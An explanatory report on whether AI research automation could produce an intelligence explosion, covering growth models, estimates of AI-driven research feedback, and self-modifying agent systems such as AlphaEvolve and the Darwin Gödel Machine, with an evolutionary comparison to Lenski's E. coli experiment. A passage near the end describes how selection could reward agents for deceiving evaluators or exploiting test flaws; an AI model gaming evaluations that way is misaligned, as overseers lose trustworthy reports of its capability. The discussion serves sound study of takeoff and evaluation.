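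Another possible obstacle is that today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already developed. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. If AI has to form new concepts from raw observations and check them against the physical world, the speed of experiments will limit how fast the feedback loop can run. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of human-level systems might still achieve far more than people can.

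### When growth accelerates

Whether a loop speeds up depends on how the rate of improvement changes as ability rises. Many researchers model this with a single equation:

growth in A per unit of time = k × A^r

Here A is the ability or efficiency of AI, k sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly progress depends on the level already reached. If r is 1, AI that is twice as good improves twice as fast, so A grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If r is between 0 and 1, A still gains more each year than the year before, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

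If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite at a definite date. Mathematicians call this point a singularity. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line (a vertical asymptote) at that date.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | The same | Exponential |
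| 1.5 | 29% shorter | Infinite at a definite date |
| 2 | 50% shorter | Infinite at a definite date |

For example, suppose r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year. The next takes six months and the one after that three months, so A becomes infinite after two years.

Human population once grew roughly like this. Ord describes a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that, over the last million years, the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology could support more people. A growth rate proportional to size means r is about 2, so the curve would have reached infinity if the pattern had continued. Instead, the growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since.

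Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects A to become infinite either. A model with a singularity can still describe much of the rise well, until some limit makes it fail.

### Deriving r

Economists have a standard model of how research produces new ideas, which Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth in A per unit of time = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work and poor coordination. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers produces only about 62% more progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth from a fixed number of researchers falls by about 29% each time A doubles.

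With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent of A is 1 − β. This is below 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The situation changes if AI can do the research itself. Suppose A measures the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the computing power available for running them, their number is L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

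growth in A per unit of time = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, this has the same form as the earlier equation, with r equal to 1 + λ − β. More efficient software adds λ to the exponent by providing more researchers, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7, for example, growth accelerates when β is 0.5 (r = 1.2) and slows down when β is 0.9 (r = 0.8).

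Ideas can become much harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They think AI could make up for such a decline in research productivity by running more copies. At their estimate of tenfold growth a year, effective computing power would increase 18-fold in about 15 months. But the extra copies would still have to wait for the results of their experiments.

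The derivation describes a growing number of equally able researchers, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Progress could be faster if AI also made each successor more intelligent.

Other papers define r differently. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) defines it as λα ÷ β, where α reflects how much progress depends on the researchers' labour rather than on computing power for experiments. With λ at 0.7, β at 0.5 and α at 1, this r is 1.4, whereas the exponent in the growth equation is 1.2. Both are above 1 when growth accelerates, but putting one paper's r into another's equation will give the wrong speed if their definitions differ.

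### Why generation time matters

These equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system can't contribute to the next round of research until someone has built, trained and deployed it. Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop the generation time. He proves that when improvement comes in steps, a vertical asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough.

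If A starts at 2 and grows continuously at a rate of A², its value at time t is 1 ÷ (0.5 − t), which becomes infinite at time 0.5. If improvements instead arrive once per unit of time and each adds A² to A, the first adds 4 to make 6, and the next two raise A to 42 and then 1,806. A reaches 1,806 at time 3 in this stepwise model, compared with just before time 0.5 in the continuous model.

The stepwise model passes three million at its fourth step but never becomes infinite, because by any given date it has taken a finite number of steps, each adding a finite amount.

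The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 how shrinking generation times could change this. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. Once speed has doubled, the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and the total time is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

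Computing speed would therefore become infinite after four years. But on this schedule the 20th doubling would take only two minutes, including the time to manufacture the new chips.

Ord's theorem gives two conditions for an asymptote. The generation times must add up to a finite total, as Solomonoff's do, and the gains in A must add up to infinity. Generation times can shrink too slowly to meet the first condition. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total grows without limit. Only finitely many generations are then completed by any given date, so A can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gains are. If the generation time keeps halving, adding the same fixed amount to A each generation is enough to produce an asymptote.

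Ord thinks generation times will eventually stop getting shorter. Developing a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades, and improving the training of a large model takes months. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

He considers it quite plausible that progress will pass through four phases. Ability would first grow exponentially at a pace set by human researchers, then accelerate as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth would become exponential again at a much faster rate, and it would finally level off as improvements run out.

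Takeoff can still be fast if there is a floor on generation time. If each generation is twice as good as the last and takes six months, A grows fourfold in a year. If AI reduces the generation time to one month, A grows 4,096-fold in a year, even though growth is only exponential. Because few researchers expected growth to become literally infinite, Ord's result changes the shape of the predicted curve more than the size of the possible gains. Takeoff speed depends most on how far the generation time can fall.

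Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest that more efficient algorithms could keep shortening experiments and training runs. But developers can use that efficiency either to train an equally good model in less time or to train a better one in the same time, and Eth and Davidson observe that developers are generally more excited by better models. As long as developers choose better models, the generation time will fall more slowly than efficiency rises.

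### Estimates for full automation

Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, a compromise between two other figures. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has halved about every eight months, but this leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training. The cost of running a model of a given standard has halved about every four months, but this includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

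They also consider how much labour full automation would add. They expect that within a few years, the computers that train a leading model will be able to run many millions of copies of it, up from hundreds of thousands now. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people work on AI software today. However, early systems might need thousands of seconds to do what a person does in one, in which case a million copies would do the work of fewer than a thousand people.

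Davidson and Houlden estimate how much faster software would improve if AI did all the research and computing power stayed constant. They expect an immediate speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They put their version of r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would then keep accelerating, at least at first.

Davidson and Houlden combine these estimates with a guess at how far software can improve. They estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Their range for r extends well above and below 1, so their evidence leaves open whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

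### Can more researchers replace more computing power?

Davidson and Houlden assume that extra AI researchers can partly make up for a fixed supply of computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to test this assumption. If researchers can save computing power by planning their experiments better or running smaller ones, labour and computing power are substitutes. But the two are complements if every new idea needs a large experiment, and extra researchers would soon be left waiting for computing power.

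Whitfill and Wu show that if research compute and cognitive labor are complements, software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion only if a fixed number of human researchers could also cause one. They find this fairly implausible.

They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. They estimated how much more computing power per employee the companies used as a result, and expressed this as an elasticity of substitution. Labour and computing power are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

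The basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58. The alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, and that such experiments have become far more expensive as those models have grown. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

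We can't tell from these data which model is right. The basic model's result also depends heavily on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power. A different calculation lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the dividing line, although they describe the two results as qualitatively similar.

The figures for research computing power are particularly weak. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year and final training runs took 10%. A constant error in the ratio would cancel out of the calculation, but if the true ratio changed over the years, both results could be wrong.

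### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

AI already helps with AI research, so researchers can also try to measure today's feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. Improvements compound when the number is above 1, much as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. Rapid progress alone doesn't prove that the number is above 1, because progress can have other causes, such as more spending on chips. The number can also rise above 1 before any acceleration becomes visible.

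Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their model, it would if the product of three quantities exceeded 1:

- how much software progress extra research effort produces
- how much research effort better AI adds
- how much better AI becomes as software progresses

One analysis measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It sets the return to research effort at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. From the scores of past models, it estimates the effect of software progress on ability at 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The product of these two numbers and the effect of ability on research effort therefore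 exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

The estimate of the actual effect starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive at all. The later Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In an Anthropic survey, staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching it would have required a more than ninefold gain.

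Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which suggests an even weaker feedback loop. But they think the effect per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the loop's current strength.

The threshold is also uncertain. In one listed estimate, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and a 9% effect would be enough to sustain the loop. But if the true productivity gain is only twofold, the effect is about 4% per point, which is too small to sustain the loop at either growth rate.

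A loop that passes the threshold could also slow down soon afterwards. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress would surge and then slow until AI could improve the other process.

Many past software improvements also work best with large amounts of computing power. If that supply stopped growing, AI researchers might find better algorithms that they couldn't fully use. But more capable AI also earns more money, which developers can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this wider economic loop out of their 15% threshold.

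AI's abilities may not all accelerate together. AI might quickly get better at making programs run faster, since a computer can check the result, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. This could speed up AI research without speeding up the rest of the economy as much.

### What AI companies report

Most figures on the automation of AI research come from AI companies. Besides the fourfold productivity gain, Anthropic reports that its engineers added about eight times as much code to its software per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared AI and human decisions about how to proceed with AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the human researchers in 50% of cases, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64%.

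OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure measures computing use rather than research progress, and the share may have started very small. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress either, since AI can write long programs that solve minor problems.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These are also the workers' own estimates. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, AI made experienced programmers slower.

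Cunningham and colleagues want randomised trials of how much productivity rises when researchers get a more capable model. They also ask companies to publish how much of their research budget goes to staff, experiments and running AI. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and training with rewards. If those times fell sharply as AI took over more of the work, that would be evidence that the loop was speeding up, though Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can show how far the acceleration will go.

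## AI systems that vary and select their successors

Company figures on automated AI research combine the work of AI systems with that of many people, which makes the feedback hard to isolate. Some smaller experiments are easier to interpret. In these, a language model changes a program, a test scores the new version, and good versions become the starting points for more changes. In some experiments, the program revises its own code. These systems have variation, inheritance and selection, so evolution literally describes how they work. The mathematics of evolution still needs adapting, because a program that designs its successor doesn't mutate it at random.

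### A one-way walk through possible programs

DNA mutations are usually small, random and roughly reversible. If a letter can change from A to G, a later mutation can change it back. A population therefore moves among similar genomes and can settle into a stable mix of them. An AI system, however, might write a successor that has almost nothing in common with it, and a line of such successors is very unlikely to return to an earlier design by accident. The number of different programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, although nearly all of those programs would crash or do nothing.

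Harris models self-designing AI as a one-way walk on an endless tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. The program's code determines how likely each successor is. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness. They might base the amount on the program's score on some task, or on how useful the program seems to them.

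Fitness need not rise in this model. Suppose each program designs exactly one successor, and the successor is always slightly worse. Fitness then falls towards zero, and selection can't stop the decline because there are no alternatives to select from. Fisher's theorem guarantees rising fitness only when offspring are exact copies of their parents, so it doesn't apply here.

### When the fitter parent has the worse lineage

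In the long run, the success of a program's descendants matters more than its own fitness. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of a program, and let Z(s) be the total amount of its descendants after s generations. Then

lineage exponent = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

This is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies each generation. Suppose program A has fitness 4 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 2.

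| Generation | Descendants of A | Descendants of B | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 10 | 4 | 1,024 | 99.6% |

A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2. A developer who compared only the two parents would keep A and throw away the better lineage.

A descendant's lineage exponent can't be higher than its parent's, because the parent's total includes everything the descendant's lineage will produce. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent drops below the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, though it may flourish for many generations first. Developers can't calculate the exponent in advance because it depends on programs that don't exist yet, so they can only estimate it from the descendants produced so far.

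### When fitness must rise

Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest level the process can reach if reachable fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies like itself. Harris doesn't show that both conditions are necessary, and leaves open to what extent weaker ones would be enough.

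One weaker condition is that every program has a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This sets a minimum rate of long-run growth, but average fitness can still rise and fall forever. The guarantee also fails if fitness has no upper limit, even with locked copies. A new program might be so fit that its offspring far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even though most of those offspring are useless. If this keeps happening, average fitness reaches ever higher peaks while most of the population has a fitness of zero.

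The theorem does not specify how long this process takes. Suppose 10% of a population are locked copies with fitness 2, and the rest have fitness 1. The locked copies reach 99% of the population in about ten generations. If their advantage is only 1%, they take about 680. Finding the fittest programs in the first place could also take any length of time. Once locked copies dominate, most of the population has stopped designing anything new. The theorem therefore describes a fast or slow approach to an assumed ceiling.

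The model also leaves out communication, strategic competition and coalitions among programs. Its programs don't change how they design successors in response to other programs or to people, and people don't respond to what the programs do. Two programs also can't merge their code or borrow parts from earlier systems. This last omission could matter greatly for speed, since programmers reuse code constantly.

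### Does AI development count as natural selection?

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs wherever there is variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. AI development can meet all three conditions, since companies build several models, abandon some and base new ones on the rest. But the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that the conditions don't specify where the variants come from or who does the selecting. Selection by a dog breeder meets them just as selection by a hawk does.

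The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats some evolutionary processes as more Darwinian than others. In the clearest cases, variations are small, traits pass from parents to offspring, and nobody plans the outcome. AI development is less Darwinian because developers sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and they copy ideas from competitors, so a system can inherit traits from several lineages. They also have some idea of what a change will do before they try it, and they choose which systems to keep.

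Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison, because people control which AI systems reproduce. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich say AI systems would "go feral" if they copied themselves without human supervision. Even then, the systems might plan their own development instead of undergoing blind selection.

Boudry and Friederich mainly ask whether selection will make AI selfish, but the distinction also affects forecasts of speed. The more foresight goes into each change, the less we can learn from the pace of natural selection. One objection is that engineers understand little of what happens inside a neural network, so their selection may be partly blind. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders shaped crops and animals without knowing anything about DNA, which shows that people can choose the direction of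 selection without understanding the mechanism. But choosing the direction doesn't make the search fast, because a breeder who can't predict the effect of a cross has to grow the plant to find out.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Most random changes to a computer program break it. A language model can generate changes that a programmer might make, and many more of these are worth testing. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early example, Evolution through Large Models, in which a language model trained on code supplied the mutations.

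Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. A language model wrote new versions from prompts that included earlier ones, and an automatic test scored each version. In its best-known result, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, where the previous record was 496. FunSearch needed millions of samples from the language model, and larger models brought no benefit.

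Its successor can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and typically needs only thousands of samples. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores the results. The system then repeats the following steps:

- It draws a parent program from its database, along with other programs for inspiration.
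- It asks a Gemini model to edit the parent.
- It runs the edited program and scores it.
- It adds promising programs to the database.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve returns only correct, highly ranked programs to its database. It also preserves variety, for example in program length and complexity, so that the database doesn't fill up with near-copies of the current best program.

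One evolved program led to a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate, so 2,000 candidates could take 200,000 computing hours. Unless many computers share each test, the next generation has to wait for the results.

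AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs other than itself. A better way to multiply matrices, for example, doesn't directly make it better at suggesting edits. Two partial exceptions are that it can evolve the instructions it gives to its language model, and that it found faster code for training Gemini, the model it relies on. Google reported that this code cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. At that rate, halving the training time would take about 70 rounds of improvement, and each round would have to wait for a new model.

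People still do important parts of the selection. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months refining the goals and constraints they gave to AlphaEvolve. They often discovered what they had left out only when they saw the results. Even if the search for programs gets faster, people still need time to decide what a good program should do.

Other developers soon built similar systems. About five months after AlphaEvolve, *CodeEvolve* (2025) presented an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison wasn't on equal budgets, but it somewhat supports Hanson's expectation that competitors will copy useful innovations quickly.

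### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for realistic AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

The system begins with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chooses an agent from an archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the agent failed and proposes one general improvement. The agent then edits its own code to add that improvement, producing a new agent.

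The new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks. If it still works, it attempts about 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest candidates then attempt another 140. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, even if it scores poorly. About 51% of the new agents met this requirement.

The system is more likely to select parents with high scores and few working offspring. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks and has four working offspring, while another solves 30% and has none. The formula gives the first a weight of 0.10 and the second 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent. This makes the search less likely to get stuck building on an agent that scored well early.

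Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, the best agent rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. The original agent could only view or overwrite whole files, while later agents could view chosen lines and replace small pieces of text. Later agents also made several attempts at a problem and used another model to pick the best one.

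The gain on Polyglot was partly an effect of selection. The 38% score came from the same 50 tasks that the system had used to compare agents. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% and the original scored 14.2%, so the improvement shrank from 24 points to 16.5. The top scorer among many candidates has usually been somewhat lucky or is unusually well suited to the test. Still, the overall result was repeatable, as three runs on the smaller test averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

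### What happens without the archive or self-modification

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system that lacked one of its features.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

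Progress almost disappeared without the archive, because one bad change damaged the agent that had to make all the later ones. Keeping old agents partly serves the same purpose as Harris's locked copies, since a good design survives even if its successors are poor. Unlike a locked copy, an archived agent can still produce new designs.

Always choosing the current top-scoring agent also worked worse. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best final agent scored below their parents, so a developer who rejected every decline in score would have ended that line early. As in the example of A and B, the fitter parent had the worse prospects.

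The most direct test of self-improvement is the row in which the original agent makes every change. The SWE-bench score still nearly doubled, from 20% to 39%, so most of the total gain didn't require the agents to get better at modifying agents. The full system gained another 11 points, which suggests that its agents did get better at it. 51% of its new agents also worked, compared with about 33% when the original agent made all the changes.

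The budgets weren't equal, however. The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run with a fixed modifier cost about $10,000. That is roughly $730 per point gained by the full system and $530 per point gained without self-improvement. Later points may well be harder to gain, and Zhang and colleagues found that the fixed modifier's progress soon tapered off. But without a comparison at equal cost, we can't tell how much of the 11-point difference came from self-improvement and how much from extra spending.

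### Systems that also change how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed procedure for deciding what to improve. It also depends on its task and its method of self-improvement both being programming. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed part of this restriction. Their program includes both the agent that does a task and the agent that proposes improvements, and it can edit either. The system still uses an archive and favours parents with good scores and few working offspring. On Polyglot it made gains similar to those of the earlier system, although its designers hadn't tailored it to programming. It also improved at reviewing scientific papers and at designing rewards to train robots. It made little or no progress when either the archive or self-improvement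 was removed.

Some changes were to the method of improvement itself. For example, the program added a lasting memory and began tracking how well earlier versions had performed. The researchers then moved programs that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The programs produced better graders, and nearly all of this benefit came from the part that proposes improvements. This is stronger evidence that the programs had learned how to improve than a higher score on the original tasks would be, because their skills at those tasks contributed little.

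Other successors change how the search chooses parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure for a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. This measure resembles Harris's lineage exponent, although the machine can evaluate only a limited number of descendants. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works on a problem, without waiting for a separate evolutionary run.

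*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) explores self-improvement through shared experience. This sharing turns a family tree into a network, which Harris's model can't represent. Sharing could speed up a search by letting a lineage use discoveries made by other lineages, much as sex does in evolution.

### Do the improvements transfer?

An improvement that works with only one model or test adds little to general AI progress. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine in new settings, without evolving them further.

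| New setting | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of o3-mini | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of o3-mini | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
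| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, especially the gain of about 40 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Polyglot results provide little support, since the evolved agent gained only a little over one point with each new model. That agent's code may have mainly compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

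On the full Polyglot benchmark, 80 rounds of self-modification raised the agent's score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Keeping the original code but replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it slightly more, to 32.0%. On SWE-bench, however, the original agent did no better with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly all the improvement came from the evolved code. Good tools can therefore help a model use abilities that it already has but can't use well without them.

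### Do the gains speed up?

The experiments show that agents can get better at producing successors, but they don't show lasting acceleration. *Hyperagents* states that its results don't establish this. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run of the Darwin Gödel Machine would have continued to improve.

Benchmark percentages are a poor way to tell whether improvement is speeding up. They can't exceed 100%, and the last tasks are often the hardest, so scores could rise steadily even if the ability to solve problems were growing faster and faster. Scores could also level off only because the easy tasks had run out.

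The run on SWE-bench produced 80 agents in about two weeks, two at a time, so each took around eight hours. This is much faster than training a new language model, but nothing in the design made later generations quicker. Stronger agents had to pass more tests and generally cost more to run.

Testing also used most of the money. Evaluating an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and roughly 41 of the 80 agents worked well enough to reach that stage, so these evaluations alone cost about $14,000 of the $22,000. Even if the agents could rewrite their code instantly and for free, the tests would still take time and money.

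Another limit is that the tests stayed fixed. Once agents master a benchmark, selection can continue only if someone supplies a harder one. Agents may also learn to raise their scores without becoming more useful. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposed improvements could see the private tests for failed tasks, although Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of hard-coded answers. Harris shows that if capability and deceiving evaluators both raise a program's fitness, selection can increase both traits. The score would then overstate how quickly capability was growing. Automatic tests remove the reward for fooling people, but programs can still exploit flaws in the tests.

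The language models' weights didn't change in any of the self-modification runs. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve worked better with stronger models, and Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model limits what their system can achieve. This fits Ord's expectation that gains from rewriting the tools around an unchanged model will run out quickly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the code that trains their own models, which would remove this limit. But the system would then have to train a model before it could score each new agent. If training took a month, a run of 80 agents, two at a time, would take more than three years instead of two weeks.

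## How predictable new abilities are

Zhang and colleagues could expect the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine to improve, but they didn't know beforehand which tools the agents would write for themselves. Predicting overall progress is a different problem from predicting particular new abilities, and forecasts of takeoff often confuse the two. Yudkowsky claims that someone who had watched one kind of search could not have predicted the next. His claim is about particular developments, so a smooth overall trend doesn't refute it. Lenski's *E. coli* experiment provides evidence on both problems, because his laboratory has tracked the same populations for decades and can rerun parts of their history.

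### A smooth curve from twelve populations

Lenski started all 12 populations from one ancestral strain and gave them identical conditions. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid that contains a little glucose. The bacteria multiply about 100-fold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample. Thawed bacteria grow normally, so a strain can compete against its ancestors in the same flask. Its fitness is its growth rate divided by its competitor's.

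In the early years, one mutation after another with a large benefit took over each population, so fitness in a single population rose in steps. The average across populations was much smoother and gradually flattened, as slides by Lenski (2017) show. Michael Wiser and colleagues (2013) fitted two formulas to the first 50,000 generations. If w is mean fitness relative to the ancestor and t is time in generations, the formulas are

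power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007t ÷ (t + 4431)

Fitness can never exceed about 1.70 under the hyperbolic formula, whereas under the power law it can rise without limit, though ever more slowly. The power law predicts that fitness rises by about 46% over the first 10,000 generations but only about 2% between generations 40,000 and 50,000. It fitted the data better, and when Wiser and colleagues fitted it to only the first 20,000 generations, it predicted later fitness accurately.

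*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested both formulas against new data from more than 1,100 competitions. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, mean fitness in nine of the populations rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbolic formula 1.3%. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* (Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito, 2018) found that a related model also predicts how quickly several other species adapt.

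Overall progress in a constant environment can therefore be quite predictable, even though the mutations behind it are random. But a curve can fit that progress well and still reveal little about its causes. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve alone barely distinguishes between competing models of how mutations affect one another. A forecaster can extend such a curve without understanding its causes, but won't know what could make the forecast fail.

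### The bacteria that ate citrate

Lenski and colleagues left three populations out of their test because the usual method no longer worked on them. One of the three had begun to live on something other than glucose.

The liquid also contains citrate, about 12 molecules for every molecule of glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces this to a recipe from 1950, in which extra citrate made penicillin more lethal to the bacteria. Later laboratories kept the recipe for experiments that didn't need the citrate. *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, so the citrate was a potential food that the bacteria weren't using.

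By generation 31,500, a few cells in one population could use citrate very weakly. By about 33,000, their descendants used it well and had become the majority, and the population had grown several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations. No one could have predicted from the fitness curve whether or when this would happen.

The ability to use citrate may have come from a very rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or earlier mutations may have made it easier to evolve. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*. From frozen samples, they revived 270 clones, each descended from a single cell, from different stages of the population's history and let them evolve again. Thirteen of the clones produced a total of 17 new citrate users, and all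 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. This pattern suggests that something had changed by then to make the ability more likely to evolve.

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, worked out what had happened. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally inactive in the presence of oxygen. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a second copy of this gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. The researchers divide the process into three stages:

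- Potentiation, when earlier mutations make the ability possible.
- Actualisation, when it appears in a weak form.
- Refinement, when further mutations make it effective.

To test for potentiation, they put many copies of the new arrangement into four strains. The strain from the branch that had produced the citrate users grew well on citrate, while the original ancestor and strains from two other branches grew poorly.

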